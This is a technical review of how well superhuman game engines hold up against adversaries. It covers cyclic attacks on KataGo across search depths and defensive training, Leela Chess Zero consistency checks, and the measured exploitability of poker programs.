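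Suppose that c is 1 and that the untried move's assumed value is 0.1 below the value of the engine's favourite. The favourite already has nearly all the visits, so its own bonus is close to zero. The search first tries the other move when

prior × √visits = 0.1, which gives visits = (0.1 / prior)²

With a prior of 0.001, that takes about 10,000 visits, and with a prior of 0.0001 about a million, because dividing the prior by ten multiplies the search needed by a hundred. Real engines adjust the constant during the search, so their thresholds will differ, but they have the same problem. In Lan and colleagues' example of KataGo failing to capture a white group, 50 visits were too few because the policy network gave the capturing move a tiny prior.

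Trying the right move once may not be enough either. In a cyclic attack, KataGo's value network predicts an easy win whether or not KataGo saves the ring, so the saving move scores no better than any other. The search has to reach a position that the network evaluates correctly, often just before the capture. When all moves seem equally good, the formula divides the visits in proportion to the priors. If every move in the critical sequence has a prior of 10%, one visit in ten reaches the first move, one in a thousand reaches the third, and one in a million reaches the sixth. Making the sequence two moves longer multiplies the search needed by a hundred.

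Some attacks are easy for search to detect. The pass attack ends the game within two moves, so a search that looks that far ahead reaches the actual result and doesn't need the value network. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the pass adversary won all 160 games against KataGo without search but only 15% at 8 visits. When the adversary ran KataGo's full search to predict each reply, it won 88% at 8 visits and 8% at 16. The hand-written attacks that play random moves near the edge or anywhere on the board stopped working well at 4 visits.

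### Added stones and the first fifty visits

In 2022, Lan and colleagues attacked KataGo at five levels of search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. The table shows the share of games in which they found a position that KataGo misjudged (value attack) or misplayed (policy attack), at the 0.5 threshold.

| Attack | 1 visit | 5 visits | 10 visits | 25 visits | 50 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
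| Value, one stone | 100% | 89% | 89% | 84% | 53% |
| Value, two stones | 100% | 95% | 95% | 89% | 58% |
| Policy, one stone | 84% | 100% | 95% | 79% | 21% |
| Policy, two stones | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |

Most of the improvement comes between 25 and 50 visits. Below that range, a little search made KataGo's choice of move less robust. The one-stone policy attack succeeded in 84% of games against the bare network and in all of them at 5 visits. The difference is only three games, but the attack also had to test far fewer positions per game, about 3,300 at 5 visits compared with 18,300 against the bare network. At 50 visits, it had to test about 89,500.

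Lan and colleagues conclude that a small search can't recover from the network's bad suggestions. That explains why a few visits don't help, but not why they do harm. One possible reason is that an engine with one visit uses only its policy network, while one with five also uses a few value estimates. KataGo's value network was easier to mislead than its policy network, so a small search may add new errors before it has enough visits to correct the old ones.

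More visits made KataGo stronger across this range. But the network without search was harder to fool with the one-stone policy attack than KataGo with 5 or 10 visits, so Kendall's tau between strength and robustness is only 0.6 for that attack.

The fall at 50 visits may also be slightly exaggerated. The examiner was KataGo with 800 visits, so the more the victim searches, the more it resembles the examiner, and the two will agree more often even when both are wrong. The examiner's hint should limit this effect. Lan and colleagues report success rates only up to 50 visits, but one of their examples is a losing move by an engine with 100 visits.

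### Inconsistent evaluations in chess

Chess consistency tests avoid this problem because they don't need an examiner. In 2023, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* reported how Leela Chess Zero's failures changed with search. Increasing the number of visits eightfold, to 3,200, cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The number of failures fell in nearly a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, whatever size of gap counted as a failure, so each doubling of search removed roughly 30% to 45% of the remaining failures.

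The failure rate falls steadily but never reaches zero. If a check fails once in 1,000 positions and each doubling of search removes 40% of failures, reducing the rate to one in a million takes between 13 and 14 doublings, or more than 10,000 times as much search.

An attacker can also cancel out the improvement by deliberately looking for positions where the engine fails. Rotating or reflecting random boards without pawns changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases at 400 visits and 0.05% at 1,600. When the researchers used their genetic algorithm to look for such cases at 1,600 visits, they found them in 0.2% to 0.5% of boards, depending on the run, which is a higher rate than random sampling found at 400 visits.

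### The cyclic attack at very high visits

Wang and colleagues tested their cyclic adversary against much larger searches.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and it still lost 36 games out of 50. Its loss rate fell from 82% at a million visits to 72%, but that is a difference of only five games and could be chance. KataGo also ran 1,024 parallel search threads at 10 million visits, compared with 10 threads at a million, and extra threads make an engine weaker for the same number of visits.

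The adversary's win rates could fall with more search even if KataGo understands rings no better. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies without accounting for KataGo's search, so the predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also form fewer rings for unrelated reasons, which would give the adversary fewer chances to attack them.

The first of these effects was large. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, reviewed the nine games that the adversary lost at a million visits. In five of them, the adversary had already trapped a ring and had a won position, but let KataGo escape. KataGo had therefore made a losing mistake in at least 46 of the 50 games (92%), although it lost only 41 (82%). The researchers returned to those five positions and had the adversary use some search to predict KataGo's replies. It then found the winning move in all five. Two positions needed only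 10 simulated visits per reply, and the hardest needed 100,000.

To measure KataGo's judgement without these complications, the team took ten games KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits against an earlier version of the adversary. Pelrine found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won, and the team let KataGo search it for longer. KataGo preferred a winning move in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000. More search therefore improved KataGo's judgement as well as confusing the adversary.

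The adversary could partly make up for this with more training. In 25 games that the earlier version won, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save itself. In 25 of the final version's wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. A difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 70 comparisons. The shortest traps, with three moves between the mistake and the capture, no longer appeared. Of six such traps checked from the earlier games, KataGo solved five with 500,000 visits. In the sixth, it chose the wrong move after a million visits and found the right one at 2.5 million.

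The longer traps were much harder for KataGo to avoid. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five positions tested, which came from games it had lost with a million visits. A billion is around 100 times as many visits as engines typically use in tournaments against each other. The result is less surprising given that the search divides its visits among the candidate moves at each turn. If each move in the sequence has a prior of 10%, a thousand times as much search reaches only three moves further.

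### Why some attacks fade and others persist

In 2024, Tseng and colleagues ran similar tests on versions of KataGo that had trained against cyclic attacks. Some new attacks that worked well at 512 visits almost never worked at 4,096, while others still worked at 65,536.

One attack that weakened with more search was the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives the adversary two stones and then can't recapture because the move would repeat an earlier position. It won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply beyond 1,024. The attack works only if KataGo searches the gift enough to rate it a good move, but not enough to find what follows. The damage comes within a small, fixed number of moves, so the attacker can't delay it to escape a deeper search. Pelrine reproduced the attack against KataGo playing without search, but failed repeatedly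 at 256 and 512 visits.

A cyclic attack doesn't have this limit. The attacker can arrange the stones so that the capture comes many moves after the mistake, and the attack works better the less KataGo searches that part of the board. Pelrine reproduced one cyclic attack against the same network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. Pelrine also beat the team's vision-transformer engine, even at 65,536 visits a move, using the attack that was easiest to carry out.

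However, some cyclic attacks become much less effective when the engine searches more. Tseng and colleagues trained three adversaries against a version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of training against such attacks. The first adversary leaves many of its own stones open to capture, and its win rate fell from 81% when KataGo used 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. The second begins by passing several times, and its win rate fell from 91% to 5% over the same range. The third encloses a small diamond-shaped group, and it still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

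Anyone who tested only the first two adversaries would have concluded that a few thousand visits make this engine nearly safe. All three trained against KataGo with at most 512 visits, so exposure to deeper searches can't explain why only the third kept working. The third used three to five times as much total computation as the others. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the starting point and luck also matter. Progress can also come suddenly, as it did for the original cyclic adversary. An attack that fails at high visits is therefore weak evidence that the engine is robust at that level of search.

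### Gains in strength and gains against attacks

An engine's improvement against an adversary can be put on the same scale as its improvement in ordinary play. Turning the Elo formula around gives the rating difference that would produce a given score:

difference = 400 × log₁₀(score / (1 − score))

The original cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, as would be expected of a player rated 623 Elo points higher. At a million visits it won 82%, which corresponds to a 263-point advantage. KataGo therefore gained 360 points against this opponent over nearly eight doublings of search, or about 45 per doubling. The adversary has no meaningful rating of its own, and the conversion only makes the win rates comparable. The table applies the same conversion to Tseng and colleagues' attacks, with gains rounded to the nearest 5 points.

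| Attack | Victim | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins | Victim's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic attack | KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 to 1 million | 97.3% to 82% | 45 |
| Cyclic attack with a large, oblong ring | KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 to 65,536 | 75% to 56% | 35 |
| Cyclic attack with a nearly fixed shape | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 to 65,536 | 65% to 27% | 70 |
| Cyclic attack around a small diamond | KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 to 65,536 | 59% to 42% | 30 |
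| Cyclic attack with many capturable stones | KataGo after nine rounds | 512 to 4,096 | 81% to 4% | 270 |
| Cyclic attack that begins with passes | KataGo after nine rounds | 512 to 4,096 | 91% to 5% | 305 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that, in ordinary play, KataGo's 2022 network gains about 1,760 Elo points between one visit and 512, or nearly 200 per doubling, and that an older KataGo network gains 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, or about 150 per doubling. The last two attacks in the table weaken faster than that, while the first four weaken at a fifth to a half of the lower rate.

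The difference adds up over many doublings. If an ordinary opponent scored 97.3% against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and KataGo gained 150 Elo points with each doubling, that opponent would score about 4% at a million visits. The adversary scored 82%. The 4% is an extrapolation, and the gains may shrink at such high visits, but they would have to shrink to an average of about 45 points per doubling for an ordinary opponent to do as well as the adversary.

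Tseng and colleagues made a more direct comparison by playing each victim against a copy of itself that had a fixed number of visits. As the victim's visits rose, its results improved more slowly against the strongest adversaries than against the copy. Such an engine needs more extra search to overcome a good attack than an ordinary opponent that beats it just as often.

Within one engine, strength and robustness nearly always rise together once the search is past its first few visits. But robustness against the most persistent attacks rises much more slowly, and KataGo still loses many of those games at any practical number of visits.

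### Why this does not rank different engines

More visits reduce the effect of a network's errors but don't correct them. Engines with different networks make different errors, so they may need very different amounts of search to find the same move. In the simplified example, an engine whose network gives the saving move a prior of 0.01 finds it after about 100 visits, while one whose network gives it 0.0001 needs a million. The second engine could still be much stronger in ordinary games, where such positions hardly ever arise.

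KataGo is thousands of Elo points stronger than the novice who beat the cyclic adversary twice, but no amount of search that anyone has tried has enabled KataGo to match the novice's results against that adversary.

More search can make an engine more robust than an equally strong rival. The hand-written version of Stockfish needed about 50 times as much search to match the neural version's strength, and the extra search probably also made it more consistent than the neural version. An engine's rating depends on both the quality of its network and how much it searches, so engines with the same rating can rely on the two to different degrees.

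## Whether further training makes a Go engine more robust

Training can remove errors in a network that more search can only work around. Ordinary self-play should remove errors that lose games, and developers can also train the engine against a known weakness. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues measured the effects of both kinds of training on Go engines. Self-play made two new networks stronger but also easier for the original cyclic adversary to beat. Training against known attacks made those attacks fail with little loss of playing strength, but newly trained adversaries still won.

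### Networks that became stronger and easier to beat

The self-play result comes from an appendix. The researchers trained two networks from random weights. The vision transformer grew from 4 blocks to 8 and then 16 over the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 graphics processor. An ordinary convolutional network with 10 blocks trained for 121 V100 days and ended up about as strong as the 8-block transformer. The researchers took copies of each network at different stages of training, estimated each copy's strength from games between engines, and played it against the cyclic adversary without search and with 256 visits a move.

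Both networks lost to the adversary more often as they grew stronger. The weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of shrinking, even though the transformer gained more than 700 Elo points after its 4-block stage. The same pattern held with an adversary retrained against the finished transformer.

Part of this trend may come from the adversary. It learned its method against KataGo, a strong engine, and it wins only if the victim builds a ring of stones and then fails to defend it. A network that has barely started to learn may do neither. Tseng and colleagues give the example of human beginners who rush to capture stones that the opponent could not have saved. These captures waste moves, but they also remove stones that an attacker might use later. Once beginners learn that the stones are already dead, they leave them on the board and lose the accidental protection.

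A low loss rate against one adversary doesn't necessarily mean that a network is robust. Each larger version of the transformer started with random weights, and the adversary's win rate dropped when it did. The win rate soon rose again as the new version learned from the old one's games. A network with random weights knows nothing about Go, so robustness can't explain the drop. To find out whether the later copies were really easier to exploit, researchers would have to train a separate adversary against each copy with equal computation, which nobody has done.

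In this experiment, several hundred Elo points of ordinary improvement did not remove the weakness. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. With just one network of each kind, Tseng and colleagues conclude only that transformers may be marginally more robust at a given strength.

### Three defences

The team also tested three ways of protecting an engine: KataGo's own training on ring positions, nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and the switch to a transformer. They trained new adversaries against each defended engine. The table compares the results with those for the undefended KataGo network of June 2022. Strength is given on the rating scale for human professionals, on which the highest rating anyone had reached by May 2024 was 3,877.

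| Engine | Strength | Adversary trained against it | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training, in V100 days | Share of engine's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 5,124 at 4,096 visits | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | no estimate | Retrained cyclic | 47% at 4,096 visits | 3,378 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 3,951 at 64 visits | Cyclic, nearly fixed shape | 65% at 4,096 visits | 4,476 | 13% |
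| | | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | 1,865 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3,967 at 64 visits | Cyclic, large oblong ring | 75% at 4,096 visits | 3,671 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 5,017 at 4,096 visits | Cyclic, small diamond | 59% at 4,096 visits | 7,337 | 26% |
| | | Cyclic, many capturable stones | 81% at 512 visits | 1,401 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 3,863 at 32,768 visits | Cyclic, crowded board | 78% at 65,536 visits | 2,632 | 467% |

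The training figures include all computation since random initialization, including the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. An attacker who downloads an existing adversary needs much less computation. The adversary that beat KataGo's May 2024 network took 293 V100 days of further training, or 0.7% of the computation used to train that network.

### KataGo's training on ring positions

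In December 2022, David Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring. By the end of 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat KataGo, but retrained versions of it still could.

The adversary trained against the December 2023 network nearly always builds the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had made many other versions of the attack fail, which forced the adversary to specialise. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, needed more than 20 attempts to copy this version against KataGo with 512 visits.

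Wu added positions from this adversary and the gift adversary to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. The researchers then trained the adversary that builds a large oblong ring. It won 75% of its games, and its results were still improving when they stopped the run to save computation.

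The large-ring adversary also won 35% of its games against the older December network with KataGo at 65,536 visits, while the earlier adversary, trained specifically against that network, had won 27%. The December network was therefore more vulnerable than it had first appeared. The researchers attribute the earlier adversary's lower win rate to its slow training schedule and to bad luck in settling on a narrow strategy that was hard to improve.

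### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's regular training includes few ring positions, and its main purpose is ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some strength for robustness, so they used many more games against adversaries:

1. They started with KataGo's June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary.
2. The engine trained on a mixture of 18% games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and 82% self-play, until its results against that adversary stopped improving.
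3. The adversary then trained against the improved engine until it won most games or ran out of its allotted computation.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 until they had completed nine rounds.

Training the engine to stop known attacks took 282 V100 GPU days over nine rounds, while the nine rounds of training the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. With 256 visits a move, the engine soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained on, and it kept winning against the earlier ones.

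However, the ninth adversary, which the engine never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. At 4,096 visits, it also won 36% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. Training on KataGo's hand-picked positions and training on the nine rounds of games apparently left some of the same weaknesses.

The ninth adversary also beat the engines from rounds five, six and eight, even at 4,096 visits. The engine had seemed to be getting safer during those rounds because their adversaries did poorly once it used 16 or more visits. Those adversaries had probably become stuck refining weak versions of the attack, and two of them had trained only briefly.

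An attacker doesn't need to follow all nine rounds. The team trained another adversary against only the final engine, starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered rings. After about 500 V100 days, it won over 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended engine. The defence protected the engine much better at higher visits, where this adversary rarely won.

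Every adversary from the nine rounds relied on rings, but the shapes inside the rings and their positions on the board varied. Human players hardly notice these differences, and in nearly all the attacks an amateur can save the ring by capturing the weak group inside it before the ring is captured. The engine, however, had to learn each variation largely from scratch.

### The vision transformer

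The transformer won two of three games against professionals and reached ninth place on KGS. To attack it, Tseng and colleagues retrained the original cyclic adversary for 409 V100 days. The attack took a lot of computation relative to the transformer's own training. The retraining alone took 73% as much, and the new adversary's total training took several times as much, mainly because the transformer had trained so briefly.

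The retrained adversary also often beat the 10-block convolutional network, which it had not trained against, so its attack can't depend on something peculiar to transformers.

### How far robustness moved while strength stayed the same

KataGo's networks of December 2023 and May 2024 differ by only 16 Elo points in ordinary play at 64 visits. Over the same months, one cyclic adversary's win rate against KataGo fell from 65% to 3%. By the Elo formula, KataGo improved by about 710 points against this opponent. The two comparisons use different visit counts, but that can't plausibly explain so large a gap.

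After nine rounds of defence, KataGo was more robust but 107 Elo points weaker than the network it started from. Its losses to the original adversary fell from 97% of games to a few percent. It also did better against adaptive attacks, in which the adversary is trained against the network it plays. At 4,096 visits, the best adversary trained against the undefended network won 97.3% of games, an advantage of 623 Elo points, while the best one trained against the defended network won 59%, an advantage of 63 points.

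At equal computing time, the four KataGo networks with strength estimates rank from strongest to weakest as May 2024, December 2023, June 2022 and the nine-round engine. By the best result of an adversary trained against each at 4,096 visits, they rank from most to least robust as the nine-round engine, December 2023, May 2024 and June 2022. The rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on four, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.33. With only four engines, two unrelated rankings would give a tau this low or lower nearly 40% of the time. The adversaries also had different amounts of training, and the large-ring adversary's results make the robustness order of the December and May networks doubtful.

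These results favour the view that strength and robustness are separate, because developers improved one while the other hardly changed or fell. They give less support to Morse's view that developers can fix each weakness once somebody finds it. His view holds for particular attacks, which KataGo learned to stop within months. But "rings" covers a large family of positions, and training on some of them didn't protect KataGo against the rest.

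### Is the convolutional design to blame?

Wu at first attributed the weakness to convolutional networks, which pass liberty counts from stone to stone and so may count a ring's liberties twice. All the engines known to lose to cyclic attacks at the time probably used such networks. A transformer can connect distant points directly, so it doesn't need to pass counts around the ring, yet Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer had the same weakness. They conclude that the convolutional design isn't the cause, though they say a much deeper transformer might avoid the problem. They doubt that slightly more depth would help, since their transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, where the distances are short.

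The hybrid network, which mixes convolutional and transformer blocks, seems to show the opposite. It was slightly stronger than a purely convolutional network, and the original adversary beat it far less often. Ju and colleagues also found that it better predicted who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game, with an average squared error of 1.07 compared with 2.58. They then tested ladders, in which one side chases a group diagonally across the board and the result can depend on a single distant stone. They froze both networks and trained a small extra output on each to predict whether the group would escape. The output was right 80% of the time on the hybrid and 59% on the convolutional network, so the hybrid seems better at whole-board patterns in general.

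The way the blocks are combined also affects playing strength. Ju and colleagues trained several 6-block networks by self-play on a 9-by-9 board and matched them against older KataGo networks. The best one, which had a transformer block after every two convolutional blocks, won 60.8% of its games. The purely convolutional network won 54.6% and the purely transformer one 39.9%, which fits Tseng and colleagues' finding that a pure transformer plays worse than a convolutional network for the same computing time.

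The hybrid has been tested only against the original adversary. The vision transformer also looked fairly safe against that adversary until the adversary was retrained against it. The hybrid's test was harder in one way, because every game began with a ring already on the board. Its results are therefore good evidence that it judges those rings better, but they don't show that a new adversary would fail against it. The network's design probably affects how badly an engine misjudges rings but isn't why it misjudges them in the first place.

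### Is self-play too narrow?

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a more likely cause. An engine that only meets opponents with its own habits may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. In another example, the vision transformer lost one of its three games against professionals after misplaying the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated opening sequence. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness until Wu added positions from the sequence to its training. KataGo now starts about 14% of its self-play games from various unusual positions. The transformer's training included no such positions, and it developed the same weakness. When the same professional agreed to avoid the Flying Dagger in the next game, the transformer won.

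The effect of further training on KataGo also supports this explanation. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reported that the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many ring positions after two months in which a few tenths of a percent of training games started from such positions. If KataGo's design had prevented it from evaluating rings, the extra training should have made little difference.

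But the nine-round engine played 18% of its new games against adversaries that build rings, and it still lost to new kinds of ring. Wu offers a reason in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary for general readers. Fights around a ring vary in the size of the ring, the liberties of each group, whether the ring encloses a safe empty space, whether the group inside is alive, and much else, so the number of combinations is enormous. Fights between ordinary groups have enormously many combinations too, but self-play produces plenty of those fights. What the network learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings, and each adversary finds one or two of the many resulting gaps.

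The gift attack is another example of this, but without a ring. The mistake takes two or three moves in one small area, so a convolutional network can easily connect the relevant points. According to Wu, the rule against repeating a position, which stops KataGo from recapturing, makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and similar shapes often occur in real games where the gift is harmless. When he changed the version of the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. It had apparently learned that the shape was safe but not the rare exception.

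The weakness may not require self-play. The convolutional network that lost 70% of its ring games in Ju and colleagues' test had never played itself. It had learned from a million games between strong human amateurs, in which large rings are presumably also rare. The network was also small, so it may have misjudged rings partly because it lacked capacity, but the result suggests that the weakness depends on how rarely such positions appear in the training games, whoever plays them.

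If so, an engine would need practice against a much wider range of attacks. Tseng and colleagues think enough variety might fully protect a Go engine. They propose finding attacks faster or using training methods that keep a varied set of opponents, but they tested neither approach.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest network attacked in the work above dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues would have had to adapt their software to run them. KataGo added a still larger network in April 2026 with help from the company ZhiziGo, and by July its website listed that network as its strongest. KataGo has since also released transformer networks. In *Transformers are here*, the analysis service AI Sensei announced its switch to them and reported significantly stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but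 no tests against cyclic attacks.

Nobody seems to have published an adversary trained against any of these newer networks, which may well be more robust than the May 2024 network. As of July 2026, the latest network from KataGo's main training run had trained on about 5.9 billion positions, compared with 4.3 billion for the May 2024 network. If the share of games starting from rings has stayed the same, the newer network has had more than twice as much training on them.

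Morse's claim that the ring trick no longer works may therefore be true of the versions of the trick that people know. The May 2024 network likewise almost never lost to the adversaries it had practised against, but the team then trained a new adversary that could beat it. The KataGo project also rates its networks only by their games against each other, so those ratings would be of little use for detecting any remaining weakness to rings.

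## Poker, Diplomacy and Pokémon: results against opponents and worst-case losses

Poker players hide their cards, and Diplomacy and Pokémon players choose their moves at the same time, so a predictable player reveals what it holds or what it is about to do. Only an opponent that knows the player's patterns can exploit them, so a program can beat everyone it normally meets and still lose heavily to an opponent that has studied it. In Go, by contrast, an engine loses nothing by always answering a position with the same good move, because its opponent already sees the whole board.

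### How a profitable habit becomes a weakness

In a simple example of the last bet in a poker hand, the pot holds 100 chips, and the first player has the best hand half the time and a worthless hand the other half. That player can bet 100 chips or check (decline to bet). If the first player bets, the opponent can call (match the bet) or fold (give up the pot). The first player always bets the best hand and only has to decide how often to bluff by betting a worthless one. The table shows the first player's average winnings.

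| First player's habit | Opponent always calls | Opponent always folds | Opponent calls half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Bluffs with half of the worthless hands | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Always bluffs | 50 | 100 | 75 |

A player who never bluffs wins the most against opponents who call too often. But an opponent who knows this player never bluffs folds to every bet, which halves those winnings. Never bluffing guarantees 25 chips fewer than the 75 that perfect play guarantees, so its exploitability is 25. Always bluffing has the same exploitability. A player who bluffs with half of the worthless hands has an exploitability of 0 but wins less against opponents who call too often.

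The last column shows results against a perfect opponent, and all three habits earn the same there. A good result against a perfect player is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Murgoci and colleagues' agent, which learns opponents' habits, came close to breaking even against a computed equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. An opponent designed to beat the agent might still win far more. Li and colleagues warn that agents tuned to beat fixed opponents can also be easy to exploit.

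### Exact worst-case losses in limit hold'em

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards are dealt face up. In the limit version, the rules fix the size of every bet. Programs have played the two-player game in the Annual Computer Poker Competition since 2006, but for years nobody knew how exploitable they were. The game has about 9 × 10^17 states, and visiting each one would take ten years at three billion states a second.

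Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, made it practical to calculate an exact best response. Their method follows only the bets and public cards, which both players can see, and handles all possible private hands together at each point. It also treats suits as interchangeable where they make no difference. Calculating an exact best response to one program then took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

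The researchers calculated the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 competition. The table lists this alongside each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program. Poker results here and below are in thousandths of a big blind per game. A player who folds every hand loses 750, and professionals aim to win at least 50.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
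|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

The two orders agree on 16 of the 21 pairs of programs and disagree on five, so Kendall's tau is 11/21, or about 0.52. Two unrelated orders would agree this well about one time in 15. The strength order is uncertain because it rests on matches against a single opponent, and the difference between the two versions of Hyperborean is within the margin of error.

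Much of the agreement between results and exploitability comes from GS6 and Littlerock, which lost clearly to Rockhopper and were also among the most exploitable. The other five programs are within 10 thousandths of each other in the results column, but their exploitability ranges from 135 to 399, and tau among them is only 0.2. Rockhopper beat or matched every other program in the table, yet a best response would win 300 a game from it, more than twice what it would win from either version of Hyperborean.

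PULPO shows why a programmer might accept high exploitability. It always makes the same choice in the same situation. This makes it easier for opponents to read, but it also helps it win more from weak ones. In 2010 it won the competition's Bankroll event, in which programs try to win as much as possible from the whole field. Johanson and colleagues conclude that low exploitability is not enough to win a competition.

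They also think that an opponent would need to know the least exploitable program's complete strategy in advance to win even 135 a game from it. Exploitability may therefore overstate the practical risk for a program whose strategy is secret.

Results over several years support the view that programs become more robust as they get stronger. Programmers could not solve the full game at the time, so they solved a simplified version that treats similar hands as the same. Between 2007 and 2010, the University of Alberta's team solved larger and more detailed versions, and its programs became steadily less exploitable. Its program Polaris beat professionals at limit hold'em in 2008, but the five strategies it used were exploitable for between 227 and 264, about five times what a professional hopes to win.

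More training on the same simplified game did not always help. Johanson and colleagues tracked two strategies through billions of training steps, during which both came closer to perfect play in the simplified game. Their exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first, then rose slowly because the strategies had begun to fit details of the simplified game that don't exist in real poker.

In 2015, the program Cepheus essentially solved limit hold'em, so programs for that game no longer have to be meaningfully exploitable.

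### Local best response

No-limit hold'em is far larger, because players can bet any amount up to all their chips. It has more than 10^160 decision points, too many to compute an exact best response. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a method called local best response, which needs less computation. It plays ordinary hands against a program and can look up how often the program would take each action with any hand the program could be holding.

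1. At the start of a hand, local best response treats every pair of private cards that the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the program, it updates these probabilities. Suppose that two hands were equally likely, and that the program would raise 80% of the time with one and 20% with the other. If the program raises, the first hand is now four times as likely as the second.
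3. On its own turn, it considers folding, calling and a fixed list of bets. For each bet, it works out how often the program would fold at once and which hands the program would continue with.
4. It assumes that neither player will bet again after that, and calculates its chance of winning by dealing out all possible remaining cards.
5. It chooses the action with the highest expected profit, or folds if no action has a positive one.

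For a bet of size b, when there is no earlier bet to match, the expected profit is

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + b) − (1 − w) × b]

where f is the chance that the program folds and w is the chance of winning if it calls. Suppose that the pot holds 100 chips and the bet is 100. If the program folds half the time, and local best response wins 40% of the remaining hands, the bet is worth 50 + 0.5 × (80 − 60) = 60 chips. If local best response would win half of all hands by checking, checking is worth only 50, so it bets.

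Step 4 is unrealistic because the players usually do bet again, but local best response uses this assumption only to choose its moves. It plays the hand out under the real rules, so its average winnings are those of a legal strategy. A true best response must win at least as much, which makes the result a lower bound on exploitability.

The bound can be far too low because local best response looks only one action ahead, so it tends to bet too early, before the program's play has revealed much about its cards. Against the 2013 version of Hyperborean, it won 619 a game when it could choose from many bet sizes in every round, but 5,062 when it had to check and call through the first two of the four rounds.

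### Programs that nearly tied

The top three programs in the 2016 no-limit competition were very close, with every match among them decided by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind a game. Slumbot lost to the winner, Baby Tartanian8, by 12 thousandths, and the third program, Act1, lost to the other two by an average of 17. Lisý and Bowling used local best response to test Slumbot, Act1 and two older versions of Hyperborean. They also tested Full Cards, a program that never groups similar hands but plans for only two bets, the size of the pot and all its chips.

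Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (*DeepStack*, 2017) later used the same method on DeepStack, a different kind of program. The table shows how much local best response won per game under different restrictions on its bets. Negative numbers are losses.

| Bets allowed | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only folding and calling | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 | −428 |
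| Pot-sized and all-in, late rounds only | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 | −383 |
| 56 sizes, late rounds only | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 | −775 |
| 56 sizes, second round only | 983 | 1,227 | 847 | 1,008 | −602 |
| 56 sizes, every round | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 | not tested |

Lisý and Bowling are 97.5% confident that each of the four competition programs can be made to lose more than 3,180 a game. That is over four times the 750 a program would lose by folding every hand, and over 130 times the largest margin in the matches among the top three. The competition results therefore did not show how much these programs could lose. The researchers couldn't test Baby Tartanian8 before their deadline, but they expected it to be highly exploitable because its developers had saved disk space by replacing random choices with fixed ones.

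Most of the weakness came from treating similar hands as the same. Local best response won 3,852 a game from the 2014 version of Hyperborean using only pot-sized and all-in bets, which Hyperborean had prepared for. Full Cards kept every hand separate but was weak against bet sizes it had not planned for. Local best response lost to it when limited to the two planned sizes, but won 2,403 a game with 56 sizes.

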